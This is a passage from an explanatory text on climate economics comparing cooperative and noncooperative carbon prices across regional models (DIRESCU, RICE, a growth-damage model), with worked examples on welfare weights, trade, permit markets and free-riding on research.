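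Even modest benefits from one region's adaptation to the other could reverse DIRESCU's result. The warmer climate of the equilibrium raises damage by roughly 14%, so if protection in one region also saved the other more than about 14% of what it saved at home, the planner would choose more adaptation than the regions do. Shared protection, such as a sea wall that also shielded the neighbour, would also give the neighbour less reason to cut its emissions. Vardar and Zaccour acknowledge that their results would differ if adaptation had such spillovers.

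Protection can also harm other regions by causing emissions. Giraudet and Guivarch model a warm region that uses more air conditioning as temperature rises and a cold region that uses less heating. Energy use in the two regions is

warm: ε − q + dT, and cold: ε − q − bT,

where T is warming, q is the region's own investment in saving energy, and ε is a basic level of energy use. Adaptation here is an automatic response to temperature, and regions choose only q.

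Nature removes a share s of the warming each year. Air conditioning adds a share d and reduced heating subtracts a share b, so the overall rate of removal is s + b − d. If s is 5%, d is 3% and b is 1%, the rate drops from 5% to 3% a year. With the same investment in saving energy, the warming eventually becomes two thirds greater than it would be if neither region's energy use responded to temperature.

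The cold region ignores the extra air conditioning that its emissions cause elsewhere, so it cuts emissions too little. The warm region ignores that its cuts keep the cold region colder and raise heating bills there, so it cuts more than a planner would want. Giraudet and Guivarch call this free driving. Their model has no strategic effect because costs rise linearly with temperature.

Whether the world ends up too warm or too cool depends on which mistake is larger. It is too warm if

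d/b > δ_c/δ_w,

where δ_c and δ_w measure how expensive energy savings are in the cold and warm regions. If the warm region's harm per degree is twice the cold region's gain, the world ends up too cool only when saving energy costs less than half as much in the warm region as in the cold one. Giraudet and Guivarch consider this unlikely. India, for example, faces both severe damage and high costs of cutting emissions, while Russia may gain from warming and can cut emissions cheaply.

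## Can a region's carbon price be higher without cooperation?

A region that bears most of the harm from warming can charge more for carbon on its own than a cooperative planner would charge there. Cai, Brock and Xepapadeas (2023), in *Climate Change Impact on Economic Growth*, found this for the tropics in a model where warming slows economic growth. The tropical region's initial price is 137 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide without cooperation and 117 under the planner. The rich North's is 49 dollars without cooperation and 806 under the planner. Both comparisons depend on how the planner weighs rich against poor and on whether it can move money between them.

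### A model in which warming slows growth

The 2023 model splits the world economy into the same two regions as DIRESCU, the North and everything south of it. The southern region is called "the tropics" from here on, since there is little economic activity farther south. The model has no adaptation, sea level rise or tipping event, but warming causes much more damage than in DIRESCU, mostly in one region.

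In DIRESCU, warming lowers a region's output in the year it occurs. In the 2023 model, it lowers productivity, the output a region gets from given amounts of capital and labor. In the main case, each year's warming keeps lowering productivity for ten years, by less each year. Cai and colleagues fitted this damage to 2018 projections by Burke, Davis and Diffenbaugh for 165 countries. In those projections, even if global warming is kept to about 1.5°C, tropical output per person in 2099 is $28,269, compared with $42,905 without climate damage, while the North loses almost nothing. One degree of warming beyond the 2015 level immediately lowers output by 12.1% in the tropics and 1.2% in the North, and two degrees lower it by 39.1% and 3.2%.

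The noncooperative solution is an open-loop equilibrium, so there is no strategic effect. Because the model has 29 state variables, 20 of which record past temperatures, a feedback solution would have needed a supercomputer that Cai and colleagues did not have. No money or goods move between the regions in either solution.

Global warming stays just below 1.5°C this century with cooperation and just below 2°C without it. Without cooperation, the tropics are 1.8°C warmer in 2100 than in 1900, instead of 1.3°C, and the North is 2.7°C warmer instead of 2.1°C. The lack of cooperation costs the North 3.1% of its output in 2100 and the tropics 20%.

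The North's noncooperative price of 49 dollars is almost the same as DIRESCU's 50 dollars, but the tropical price is more than three times DIRESCU's 41 dollars.

### Why the tropics charge more on their own

Under the planner, the North stops emitting in the first year. Without cooperation, its carbon price is 49 dollars a ton, and the model's cost formula implies that the North would prevent only about a third of its industrial emissions at that price. The tropics prevent about 51% of theirs instead of about 47%, but this makes up for very little of the difference, so the world warms more.

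Extra warming also does more harm in a world that is already hotter. Another tenth of a degree would lower tropical productivity by about 3% at the temperature the tropics reach in 2100 under the planner, and by more than 4% at the temperature they reach without cooperation. The tropics have less output to lose without cooperation, but the steeper damage outweighs this, so a ton of carbon dioxide does them more harm in total and their own carbon price is higher.

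The two-country game from earlier shows how uneven the harm has to be. Keep the total harm as it was, so that one more unit of pollution costs the two countries 0.005P a year between them, but let country 2 bear a share q of it. The planner's steady-state tax is still 66.7 in both countries. In the open-loop equilibrium, the two taxes are

τ₁ = 0.05(1 − q)P and τ₂ = 0.05qP.

The two countries' taxes add up to 0.05P, where P is the stock, however the harm is divided, so the stock always settles at 2,000. Country 2's tax is then 100q, where q is its share of the harm, and it exceeds the planner's 66.7 when q is more than two thirds. If country 2 bears all of the harm, its tax is 100 and it stops emitting, while country 1 charges no tax and emits 100 units a year.

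This reversal can occur only if each additional unit of pollution does more harm as the stock grows. If every unit did the same harm, country 2's tax would be a share q of the planner's tax and could never exceed it.

Feedback rules would probably not remove the reversal in the 2023 model. Warming would harm the North so little that its emissions would hardly respond to the carbon stock. The tropics would therefore face almost no strategic effect, but the North would face one because the tropics would cut their emissions as the stock rose. This effect would lower the North's carbon price further and make the tropics even hotter.

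Cai and colleagues solved the model under six assumptions about damage. In the cases marked "permanent", warming lowers the growth rate of productivity, so the loss never fades. Prices are for 2015. The last two columns give the share of its 2100 output that each region loses without cooperation.

| | Planner, North | Planner, tropics | Equilibrium, North | Equilibrium, tropics | Output lost, North | Output lost, tropics |
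|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 806 | 117 | 49 | 137 | 3.1% | 20% |
| Main case, permanent | 1,376 | 199 | 47 | 206 | 2.9% | 23% |
| Milder damage in the tropics | 622 | 91 | 57 | 99 | 2.8% | 9% |
| Milder damage in the tropics, permanent | 933 | 138 | 101 | 132 | 4.0% | 10% |
| Severe damage in the North too | 1,048 | 156 | 268 | 126 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Severe damage in the North too, permanent | 1,417 | 207 | 319 | 164 | 2.3% | 2.2% |

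The tropical price is higher without cooperation in the first three cases and lower in the other three. It falls furthest below the planner's price when warming also severely harms the North, because the North then has its own reasons to cut emissions and the tropics no longer face a much hotter world.

The fifth case also shows that prices can be a poor measure of the loss from noncooperation. The North's price is about a quarter of the planner's, yet neither region loses as much as 2% of its output, because prices in both solutions are high enough to end emissions soon. The tropics reach zero emissions in 2044 with cooperation and in 2049 without it.

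How much warming lowers growth is uncertain. Cai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kalkuhl and Wenz, which found that temperature affects the level of productivity but found no evidence of a permanent effect on its growth. They also acknowledge that their projections may not capture how people in the tropics will adapt, for example with air conditioning. But the reversal does not require damage this large, and it depends more on how unequal the damage is between the regions. When Cai and colleagues halved the damage in both regions, all four prices roughly halved, to 424 and 62 dollars with cooperation and 26 and 76 without.

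### Why the planner charges the North so much

The planner sets a price of 806 dollars in a region that climate change barely harms. To see why, let hᵢ be the dollar value of the harm that one more ton of emissions does to region i, now and later. Let mᵢ be that region's marginal utility of consumption, the welfare that one more dollar brings there, and let ωᵢ be its welfare weight.

At a carbon price of τᵢ, preventing one more ton in region i costs τᵢ dollars, or ωᵢmᵢτᵢ in weighted welfare. The benefit is the same wherever the cut takes place. The planner cuts emissions in each region until cost equals benefit. With N for the North and T for the tropics,

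ω_N m_N τ_N = ω_T m_T τ_T = ω_N m_N h_N + ω_T m_T h_T.

If the planner gives everyone equal weight, the ω terms drop out, and the first equality becomes

τ_N / τ_T = m_T / m_N.

Each region's carbon price is inversely proportional to its marginal utility, so the rich region pays more per ton, as it did under DIRESCU's planner. This result dates from the early 1990s.

In the 2023 model, marginal utility is consumption per person raised to the power −1.45. The planner's prices of 806 and 117 dollars differ by a factor of 6.9, which implies that people in the North initially consume about 3.8 times as much as people in the tropics.

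With equal weights, the full formulas for the two prices are

τ_N = h_N + (m_T / m_N) h_T and τ_T = h_T + (m_N / m_T) h_N.

The tropics' carbon price is higher in the equilibrium than under cooperation. When the planner sets the tropical price, it counts each dollar of Northern harm as only about 15 cents, so if a ton does the North about 49 dollars of harm, this adds just 7 dollars to the price. Cooperation also cools the climate, which lowers the tropics' own harm per ton by more than 7 dollars. When the planner sets the North's price, it counts each dollar of tropical harm as 6.9 dollars, which is why the North pays so much even though most of the harm occurs elsewhere.

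The 806 dollars is a social cost of carbon, not a tax that anyone would need to charge, because the model's cost formula implies that about 360 dollars per ton is enough to end all industrial emissions in the North. A region's industrial emissions cannot fall below zero in the model's first 150 years. When Cai and colleagues allowed regions to remove carbon from the air from the start, the planner's social cost of carbon fell to 486 dollars in the North and 81 in the tropics. The equilibrium prices hardly changed, at 47 dollars in the North and 134 in the tropics. The tropical price is then 65% higher without cooperation, compared with 17% in the main case.

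### Whether the planner's taxes converge

If poor regions catch up with rich ones, marginal utilities become more equal and so do the planner's taxes. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2015; journal version 2016) found such convergence in *Non-cooperative and cooperative responses to climate catastrophes in the global economy*, which models a developed and a developing region, both facing a tipping event that would permanently lower productivity.

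In the model, the planner cannot make transfers, and the ratio of the two regions' carbon taxes equals the square of their consumption ratio. At the start, the developed region has nine times the capital and twice the output of the other. If its consumption is also twice as high, its tax is four times as high. Both regions have the same technology, so the poorer one catches up as it builds capital, and the taxes converge. Without cooperation, the taxes diverge because each region counts only its own potential loss and the regions differ in vulnerability.

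In the 2023 growth-damage model, warming itself slows the poor region's growth. Even with cooperation, output per person in 2100 is 77,484 dollars in the North and 34,927 in the tropics. If consumption has the same ratio, the planner's social cost of carbon is still about 3.2 times as high in the North as in the tropics, down from 6.9. Cai and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier model mainly to the much more unequal damage in their model.

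### One equilibrium, several gaps

A planner who can move money freely will do so until a dollar adds the same weighted welfare everywhere, so that ω_N m_N = ω_T m_T. These terms then cancel from the planner's condition, which leaves

τ_N = τ_T = h_N + h_T.

Both regions now pay the same price, which equals the total harm in dollars. When Cai and colleagues allowed free transfers, the initial price was 259 dollars in both regions.

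The equilibrium price does not depend on welfare weights, because a region acting alone maximizes only its own welfare. A weight on that welfare multiplies the cost and the benefit of an emissions cut equally, so it cancels and τᵢ = hᵢ. The equilibrium prices of 49 and 137 dollars are therefore the same under any view of justice between rich and poor. Changing the weights changes only the planner's prices, and with them the gap between the planner's prices and the equilibrium prices.

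The next table compares the equilibrium with three planners. The Negishi weights used earlier for DIRESCU set each ωᵢ to 1/mᵢ, so a dollar counts equally everywhere. Cai and colleagues did not solve their model with these weights, so the table's Negishi row is an estimate. The price would be the total harm per ton, by the formulas above, which is $186 in the climate of the equilibrium and roughly $150 in the cooler climate of the equal-weights planner.

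| Planner | Price, North | Price, tropics | Equilibrium share, North | Equilibrium share, tropics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no transfers | 806 | 117 | 6% | 117% |
| Equal weights, free transfers | 259 | 259 | 19% | 53% |
| Negishi weights (estimate) | 150–186 | 150–186 | 26–33% | 74–91% |

Without cooperation, the tropics set a higher carbon price than the first planner would set for them. Their price is lower than the other two planners would set, as the standard theory predicts. The tropical government sets the same price in all three rows, so whether it is higher without cooperation depends on the planner's ethics and on which transfers are permitted. The North charges too little in every row, and its shortfall ranges from about two thirds to 94% of the planner's price.

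The carbon price is higher with free transfers than with Negishi weights, probably because transfers make the tropics richer and so put more output at risk. The taxes of DIRESCU's planner were also sensitive to this choice, but less so.

### Equal weights or Negishi weights

*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) compares the two kinds of weights in a version of RICE with twelve regions and no transfers. The table gives 2025 carbon prices for five of the regions, in dollars per ton of carbon dioxide.

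| | United States | European Union | China | India | Africa | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 3.0°C |
| Equal weights, one world price | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 2.9°C |
| Equal weights, regional prices | 338 | 199 | 32 | 10 | 5 | 2.6°C |

Equal weights lead to lower emissions than Negishi weights in both versions. With regional prices, total industrial emissions are 21% lower because the extra cuts in rich and middle-income regions outweigh the increases in the three poorest.

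Africa has the lowest carbon price when prices can differ by region, but it would choose the highest single world price. Lang calculates that Africa's best world price is 64 dollars, compared with 30 for the United States and 7 for Russia. Africa suffers the most damage relative to its output and has the fastest-growing population, so it gains a great deal when everyone cuts emissions. But a dollar spent on cuts reduces welfare more in Africa than anywhere else. Most of the difference between the 25-dollar and 29-dollar world prices comes from the weight given to Africa's welfare. When Lang gave Africa the same temperature damage as the United States, peak warming under the equal-weights world price rose to the Negishi level.

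Negishi weights suit a model that takes the distribution of income as given. They are named after the economist Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that a competitive market reaches the outcome that maximizes a suitably weighted sum of welfare. In *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies*, Nordhaus and Yang (1996) built RICE to study how nations would choose climate policies in practice, given their own interests. In their cooperative solution, they sought an efficient policy "given the existing distribution of income". Negishi weights give the planner no reason to send money abroad, and Nordhaus and Yang considered such transfers unrealistic. The weights also lead to the same carbon price in every region, so the world achieves its emission cuts at the lowest cost in dollars.

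Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, objects that the weights freeze the current distribution of income between regions, and that few users of the models know this. In Lang's calculation, the weight on welfare in the United States in 2025 is about 70 times the weight on welfare in Africa. Lang reports that Stanton also calls the models inconsistent, because they discount harm to future generations partly on the grounds that those people will be richer, but don't apply the same reasoning to rich and poor people alive today. A more technical problem is that RICE changes the weights from one period to the next, which distorts how much regions save.

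Lang quotes Nordhaus's 2013 reply that if the distribution of income is ethically unacceptable, the maximization is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling claim to show what is best. This answers the ethical objection, but it also means that governments cannot work out what they ought to do from a Negishi-weighted tax alone. Efficiency is not enough to justify that tax either, because when transfers are impossible, the Negishi price is only one of many patterns of regional prices that are efficient, meaning that no region could gain without another losing.

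Equal weights rest on the principle that a person's welfare counts the same wherever that person lives. The models already apply this reasoning to people in different generations. Equal weights also fit the United Nations climate convention, under which countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". If nobody can send money to poor regions, regional prices based on equal weights achieve a given cut in emissions with the smallest loss of welfare, though not at the lowest dollar cost.

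Some economists reject equal weights because using them requires comparing one person's welfare with another's. The results also depend on how quickly the value of a dollar falls as people grow richer. Suppose that one region consumes four times as much per person as another. If marginal utility is inversely proportional to consumption, the planner's tax is four times as high in the rich region. If it is inversely proportional to consumption raised to the power of 1.5, as in RICE, the tax is eight times as high, and with an exponent of 2 it is sixteen times as high. Industry might also move to regions with lower taxes, although Lang argues that border carbon charges and binding emission targets could prevent this.

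Very unequal prices also waste money. At Lang's prices, the United States would spend up to 338 dollars to prevent a ton of emissions, while Africa could prevent one for little more than 5. If the United States instead paid Africa 100 dollars to prevent one more ton and emitted one more ton itself, the climate would be the same, the United States would save 238 dollars and Africa would gain about 95. The equal-weights planner keeps the 338-dollar price only because the model does not allow such payments. The case for such a high price weakens if governments find a reliable way to make them.

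## How does free-riding appear with many regions, trade and emission caps?

Without cooperation, carbon taxes fall much further below the planner's when there are many governments than when there are two. Each of DIRESCU's two blocs charges a little under half of the planner's tax. In the 1996 version of RICE, which represents about 200 countries, the average tax is only about 4% of the cooperative one. Trade spreads the harm from warming across borders but does not stop countries from free-riding. Emission caps can push the carbon price far above what any region would choose alone, if governments keep to them.

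### Two hundred countries in RICE

A game with 200 governments was too large to solve, so Nordhaus and Yang grouped the world's countries into ten regions. The United States, Japan, China, the European Union, the former Soviet Union and India each act as a single decision-maker. The other four are Brazil with Indonesia, a group of 11 large countries, one of 38 medium-sized countries and one of 137 small countries.

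A group that acted as one country would free-ride too little, so Nordhaus and Yang divided each group's benefit from emission cuts by the number of countries in it. Bulgaria and Hungary, for example, belong to a group of 38 countries. The computer solves one problem for the whole group, but the group behaves like 38 separate countries, each counting only 1/38 of the group's gain from a cooler climate and none of the rest of the world's gain.

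The carbon tax in 2000 is 6.19 dollars per ton of carbon with cooperation and averages 24 cents without it, both in 1990 dollars. When regions don't cooperate, the European Union charges the most, at 86 cents, followed by the United States at 65 cents. India charges 10 cents and the smallest countries charge one cent. Emission cuts shrink proportionally less than the taxes, from 9.7% of world emissions to 2.3%, because the first tons are cheap to prevent.

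Even the cooperative tax is tiny by current standards, partly because the model discounts future welfare by 3% a year. A rate of 1% would make the tax about four times as high. Damage in the model is also mild, as 2.5°C of warming reduces US output by only about 1.1%. The ratio between the cooperative and noncooperative taxes is more informative than the level of either.

That ratio gets slightly worse over the following decades because the countries with the most reason to act alone, the United States, Europe and Japan, make up less of the world economy as poorer countries catch up. Nordhaus and Yang point out that noncooperative effort would also fall if China broke up or if European countries set their climate policies separately.

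The next table shows how much each region gains compared with a world without climate policy, in billions of 1990 dollars.

| | United States | Japan | China | European Union | Former Soviet Union | Rest of world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without cooperation | 2.9 | 3.6 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 2.7 | 16.5 | 42.5 |
| With cooperation | 0.8 | 46.3 | 39.4 | 28.5 | 4.1 | 224.8 | 343.8 |

Self-interested policy achieves about 12% of the gain from cooperation, compared with 88% in the game between two identical countries. The United States does slightly worse with cooperation than without it because it has large emissions to cut early on, while most of the benefit arrives later, when its share of the world economy is smaller. Through 2050, cooperation lowers cumulative discounted consumption in every region except Japan.

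Nordhaus and Yang describe their noncooperative solution as time-consistent, but they found it with the usual method for open-loop equilibria. They also concede that taking other countries' policies as given is a better assumption for Chad than for China or the United States, whose climate policies influence what other governments do.

### RICE as a dynamic game

*How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies* (Chen and Shi, 2022) rewrites a later version of RICE explicitly as a dynamic game between twelve regions. The game's 17 state variables are twelve capital stocks, three carbon stocks and two temperatures. Every five years for 600 years, starting in 2020, each region chooses how much of its output to save and how much of its industrial emissions to prevent.

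Chen and Shi find the open-loop equilibrium with the same method Nordhaus and Yang used, and the regions' plans hardly change after about five rounds.

They suggest that governments could negotiate this way, announcing their plans after each round and revising them in the next. But such talks would undo cooperation. The regions begin with the planner's policies and revise them until they reach the noncooperative ones. Warming in 2620 is then about 6°C instead of about 3°C.

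The weights in the cooperative solution affect the climate far less. Chen and Shi varied developed regions' share of the total weight from almost none to almost all, with the rest going to developing regions, and warming in 2620 stayed between 2.8°C and 3.3°C.

They also propose a third kind of play, which they call receding-horizon feedback. Every five years, each region observes the climate, the capital stocks and what the other regions are doing. It assumes the others will keep their current saving and emission control rates, and makes the best plan it can for the next 25, 50 or 100 years. It carries out only the first five years of that plan before observing again and making a new one.

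Regions cut emissions less early on under this kind of play than in the open-loop equilibrium, and the world ends up slightly warmer. Shorter planning horizons lead to more warming.

Regions that play this way respond to the current state, but their rules are not a feedback Nash equilibrium. Each region expects the others not to adjust to what it does, although they will. A region that knew the others' actual rules could usually do better by changing its own. Chen and Shi define the feedback equilibrium but do not compute it for RICE.

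The two-country pollution game from earlier is small enough to compare the two. The table shows where the game settles if each country assumes its neighbour's emissions will stay constant and ignores everything beyond its horizon.

| | Steady-state tax | Steady-state stock |
|---|---|---|
| Receding horizon, no time limit | 50.0 | 2,000 |
| Receding horizon, 25 years | 48.2 | 2,072 |
| Feedback equilibrium | 46.9 | 2,124 |
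| Receding horizon, 10 years | 39.0 | 2,438 |

If the countries plan with no time limit, they end up at the open-loop steady state. Each country's assumption that its neighbour's emissions are constant is correct there, and the strategic effect is absent. A shorter horizon lowers the tax because the country ignores all harm after the horizon ends, which is unrelated to the strategic effect. At some horizon between 10 and 25 years, the tax would equal the feedback tax, but only by coincidence.

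### Why the tax follows the size of the economy

In RICE, the European Union's tax is higher than that of the United States because its economy is slightly larger. A formula can show why size matters so much. Few games of this kind can be solved analytically, but *The Carbon Abatement Game* (Hambel, Kraft and Schwartz, 2018) solves a noncooperative game between trading countries, even with random shocks to output and emissions. The calculation below is much simpler and leaves out the shocks.

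Suppose that one more ton of carbon in the air lowers country i's output by a share dᵢ, and that this effect fades at rate k a year. The country saves a constant share of its output, its population is constant, and its welfare in each year depends on the logarithm of consumption. Losing 1% of consumption then reduces welfare by the same amount however rich the country has become. Economic growth makes the loss larger in dollars, but it makes each dollar less valuable to the same degree. The two effects cancel, which leaves only the discount rate on welfare, r. The country's own harm from a ton, and therefore its tax, is

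τᵢ = dᵢYᵢ / (r + k),

where Yᵢ is its current output.

In an example with invented numbers, each extra billion tons of carbon lowers output everywhere by 0.002%, r is 1.5% and k is 0.5%. If world output is $100 trillion a year, the harm to the whole world is $100 per ton. Acting alone, a country that produces $20 trillion a year would set a tax of $20 per ton, and one that produces $50 billion would set a tax of 5 cents. The tax is proportional to output only if warming takes the same share of output in every country. A country that is twice as vulnerable as another with the same output would charge twice as much.

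The formula also gives the average tax. If emissions are proportional to output as well, the average noncooperative tax, weighted by emissions, is the following share of the cooperative tax:

s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where sᵢ is country i's share of world output. (Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl index, to measure how concentrated a market is.)

If the world consists of two equal blocs, the sum is one half, and both blocs charge 50 dollars in the example above. If one bloc splits into ten equal countries, each bears 5% of the harm instead of 50%, so its tax falls from 50 dollars to 5, even though the climate and the technology are unchanged. The other bloc still charges 50 dollars, so the average tax is 27.50 dollars. If the second bloc splits in the same way, the average falls to 5 dollars.

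In this formula, the bloc that stays together does not react to its neighbour's breakup, because every ton does the same percentage harm. It does react when each additional unit of pollution does more harm than the last, as in the two-country pollution game. If country 2 splits into ten, that game's open-loop steady state changes as follows:

| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
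| Tax in country 1 | 50.0 | 64.5 |
| Tax in what was country 2 | 50.0 | 6.5 |
| Average tax | 50.0 | 35.5 |
| Stock | 2,000 | 2,581 |

Country 1's carbon tax is now almost as high as the planner's (66.7), although the country is as selfish as before. Its higher tax only partly offsets the reduced abatement in the ten small countries. One large country can therefore have a high carbon price while free-riding is severe elsewhere.

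### What trade changes

A country that imports goods also suffers when warming hurts its suppliers. Suppose that two countries make different goods and that each always spends a share m of its income on the other's product. If the foreign harvest fails, the price of imports rises and the same income buys less. The tax formula for country 1 then has a second part:

τ₁ = Y₁[(1 − m)d₁ + m d₂] / (r + k).

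The first term in the brackets is damage at home. The second is damage abroad that reaches country 1 through import prices.

Suppose each country produces 20 trillion dollars of output a year, with r and k as before. Warming does no direct harm in country 1, but each billion tons of carbon lowers output in country 2 by 0.004%. Without trade, country 1 would set no carbon tax and country 2 would charge 40 dollars. If each spends a fifth of its income on imports, country 1 charges 8 dollars and country 2 charges 32. Country 2 charges less with trade because the price of its exports rises when warming cuts its output, so country 1 bears part of the loss.

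The two taxes still add up to 40 dollars, the tax that a planner with no wish to redistribute income would charge in each country. Trade increases the safe country's incentive to act and reduces the vulnerable country's by the same amount. This result assumes that buyers always spend the same share on imports. If they can easily switch suppliers, a country that competes with the vulnerable one may even gain from the damage there.

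Trade can also weaken carbon taxes by moving emissions abroad, an effect called leakage. A steel mill may close in a country with a high tax while a competitor elsewhere expands, and lower demand for oil in one country makes oil cheaper in the rest, so they burn more. If 20 of every 100 tons that a country prevents reappear abroad, global emissions fall by only 80 tons, and the country's best tax is a fifth lower than it would be without leakage. As with the strategic effect, others offset part of the cut, but leakage works through prices and can begin at once, even if no foreign government changes its policy.

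### Caps and permit trade

Governments have pledged to limit their emissions under the Paris Agreement, and many have set a date for reaching net zero. One extension of RICE turns these pledges into binding caps for twelve regions and adds a world market in emission permits. A region that emits more than its cap must buy permits from regions that emit less than theirs.

In this model, the permit price reaches $923 per ton of carbon (about $252 per ton of carbon dioxide) by 2050, and the world is 1.7°C warmer in 2100 than before industrialization. The solution is an open-loop equilibrium in which each region also takes permit prices as given. The algorithm raises the permit price in years when regions want to buy more permits than others want to sell, lowers it in years when they want to buy fewer, and repeats until the market balances.

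When a region prevents one more ton, it needs one permit less and also suffers a little less from warming. It therefore cuts emissions until

marginal abatement cost = permit price + regional social cost of carbon,

where the marginal abatement cost is the cost of preventing the last ton. In a run where the permit price is 845 dollars in 2050, the United States pays 1,081 dollars to prevent its last ton. The difference of 236 dollars is its regional social cost of carbon. Firms consider only the permit price, so the government would have to add a carbon tax of 236 dollars to make them cut that far.

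The case for this extra tax assumes that other regions' emissions stay the same when one region cuts its own, which cannot be true once the world cap is binding. A permit that the United States no longer needs goes to another region, which emits the ton instead. The extra tax moves emissions between regions and lowers the permit price, but total emissions remain at the cap. Governments that understood this would charge no extra tax, and every region would face only the permit price, which is the cheapest way to meet the cap. A government could still reduce world emissions by buying permits and cancelling them, but the United States would not pay 845 dollars to avoid 236 dollars of harm to itself.

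Before 2025, the caps in the model are so loose that regions have more permits than they need, so the permit price is zero and a regional tax does reduce world emissions. Trade can then raise emissions, because a region with a tight cap can buy permits that a region with a loose cap would never have used. World emissions are slightly higher with permit trade than without it until 2043. When the model holds total emissions fixed, trade benefits every region. The gain is 2.2% of consumption per person in Russia but only 0.2% in the United States.

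Warming in the model is modest because of the emission caps rather than the regions' self-interest. Warming in 2100 would be 1.62°C if every region had to reach net zero by 2050, and 1.98°C if they had until 2090.

Self-interested governments would choose much looser caps. Suppose that each government sets its own cap and can sell any permits it does not use. Issuing one more permit earns the market price p and does the region harm worth hᵢ. It also lowers the price slightly, which hurts sellers and helps buyers. Each government issues permits until the gains and losses balance. Adding up these conditions for all N regions makes the effects of the lower price cancel, because every permit that one region sells is a permit that another buys. What remains is

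p = (h₁ + … + h_N) / N.

The permit price equals the average regional harm, while a planner who did not want to redistribute income would charge the total. With twelve regions, the permit price is one twelfth of the total harm at the same climate, which is also the average of the taxes the regions would set without a permit market. In the model, the United States has the highest regional social cost of carbon in 2030, at about 198 dollars per ton of carbon. If regions chose their own caps, the permit price would be well below that, because Russia gains from warming and most other regions suffer less harm than the United States.

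The pledges also create a strong incentive to stay out of the permit market. As a participant, the United States cuts emissions at a cost of up to 1,081 dollars per ton in 2050. If it stayed out, it would stop at roughly 236 dollars per ton and still enjoy the cooler climate that the others pay for. Simulations with partial participation confirm this incentive. It can also return every year. *Endogenous Participation in a Partial Climate Agreement with Open Entry* (Sferra and Tavoni, 2013) models an agreement that countries may join or leave at any time.

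### Free-riding on research

Countries can also leave others to develop clean technology. Once one country learns to make cheap clean energy, the rest can often copy the method or buy the equipment. The country that paid for the research receives only part of the benefit, even if patents bring it some income.

The two-country game can show how this combines with low carbon taxes. Suppose a breakthrough would let both countries produce as much as they like without emissions. Each would then get the full benefit of production, worth 5,000 a year, while the existing pollution slowly disappeared.

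In the feedback equilibrium, where the steady-state stock is 2,124, the breakthrough would raise each country's welfare from about −34,800 to 62,400, a gain of 97,200. Under the planner, who keeps the stock at 1,333, each country's welfare would rise from 11,100 to 85,200, a gain of 74,100. Clean technology is worth more without cooperation because there is more pollution to get rid of.

Now let the two countries fund a one-time research programme. If they spend R between them, the chance of success is 0.001√R, so each further unit of spending adds less than the one before. A country acting alone compares the cost of more research with its own expected gain, while the planner counts the gain to both. The results are:

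| | Gain that counts | Total spending | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country for itself | 97,200 | 2,360 | 4.9% |
| Planner for research and emissions | 148,100 | 5,490 | 7.4% |
| Joint research, no joint emission policy | 194,400 | 9,450 | 9.7% |

Without cooperation, the countries spend 43% as much on research as the full planner would. This comparison understates the shortfall, because their world is more polluted than the planner's, which makes research more valuable. In that world, they should spend four times as much as they do. The last row also suggests that cooperation on research is most valuable when countries cannot agree on carbon taxes.

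Free-riding on research is extreme in this example. Each country wants total spending to reach 2,360, whoever pays, so if one spends 500 more, the other's best reply is to spend 500 less. Real research programmes are less interchangeable, because a country needs its own engineers to use foreign inventions and separate teams may try different approaches.

The prospect of a breakthrough also lowers carbon taxes slightly. A ton emitted today does less harm if the world is likely to stop polluting soon, because damage per ton rises with the stock. If the chance of success were 2% a year regardless of what the countries did, the planner's steady-state tax would be about 6% lower at any given stock, and so would the tax in the open-loop equilibrium.

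### Carbon prices that governments charge today

Governments now run 41 emissions trading systems and are developing or considering another 16, according to the International Carbon Action Partnership's *Status Report 2026* (2026). Most of the current growth is in middle-income economies. Nordhaus and Yang predicted that the largest economies would make the most effort and that small, poor countries would not lead. This growth does not clearly contradict their prediction, because several middle-income countries now have very large economies and so bear a larger share of the harm.

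The price in one of these systems is surprisingly high for free-riders. In the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, ten states in the northeastern and mid-Atlantic United States limit emissions from power plants. Permits sold for 26.73 dollars per short ton of carbon dioxide at its auction at the end of 2025, or about 29 dollars per metric ton. The ten states produce roughly 5% of world output. If worldwide harm is as large as DIRESCU's equilibrium taxes imply, a region that bears 5% of it would charge less than 5 dollars per ton.

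The price in these states applies only to power plants, so it isn't enough to conclude that they cooperate with the rest of the world. Drivers and homeowners there pay nothing under the system. A region in a model charges one price on all its industrial emissions, so it would be fairer to compare that with the states' average price over all emissions, including those with a price of zero. Even that average would miss fuel taxes, subsidies and rules such as efficiency standards, which also change what it costs to emit.

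Governments also have reasons for pricing carbon that the models leave out. Closing a coal plant gives people nearby cleaner air, permit auctions raise money, and voters may care about harm in other countries. It is hard to tell from a carbon price alone whether a government is trying to cooperate. A purely self-interested government could set a fairly high price just for the cleaner air and revenue, while one that wants to cooperate may have a low price because it can't get a carbon tax through its legislature.

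The models' predicted prices vary too widely for an observed price to refute the equilibrium. Without cooperation, the average initial price per ton of carbon dioxide is about 7 cents in the 1996 version of RICE. It is 50 dollars for the North in DIRESCU and 137 dollars for the tropics in the model where warming slows growth. Almost any price governments charge today falls in that range. A better test would look at how governments respond to one another. In the feedback equilibrium, if one large region tightened its policy for purely domestic reasons, others would relax theirs as the carbon stock fell below its expected path. That response would be small and spread over decades, and researchers would have to separate it from changes in technology, fuel prices and politics.

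## Can agreements close the gap without a world authority?

An agreement can raise carbon prices toward the planner's level without a world authority, but only if each region gains by joining and still gains by staying as the climate and the economies change. Economists have studied three ways to meet these conditions: payments between regions, coalitions that leave some regions out, and punishment for regions that cheat or refuse to join. How well each works depends largely on what the other members do when one region leaves.

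### Joining and staying

Suppose country 2 bears all the harm in the two-country game and the total harm is unchanged. The planner's tax still rises from 33.3 when the atmosphere is clean to 66.7 in steady state. Country 1 suffers no harm, so on its own it would set no tax and earn 5,000 a year. A tax of τ costs it ½τ² a year in lost output, so following the planner's rule costs it 556 in the first year and eventually 2,222 a year.

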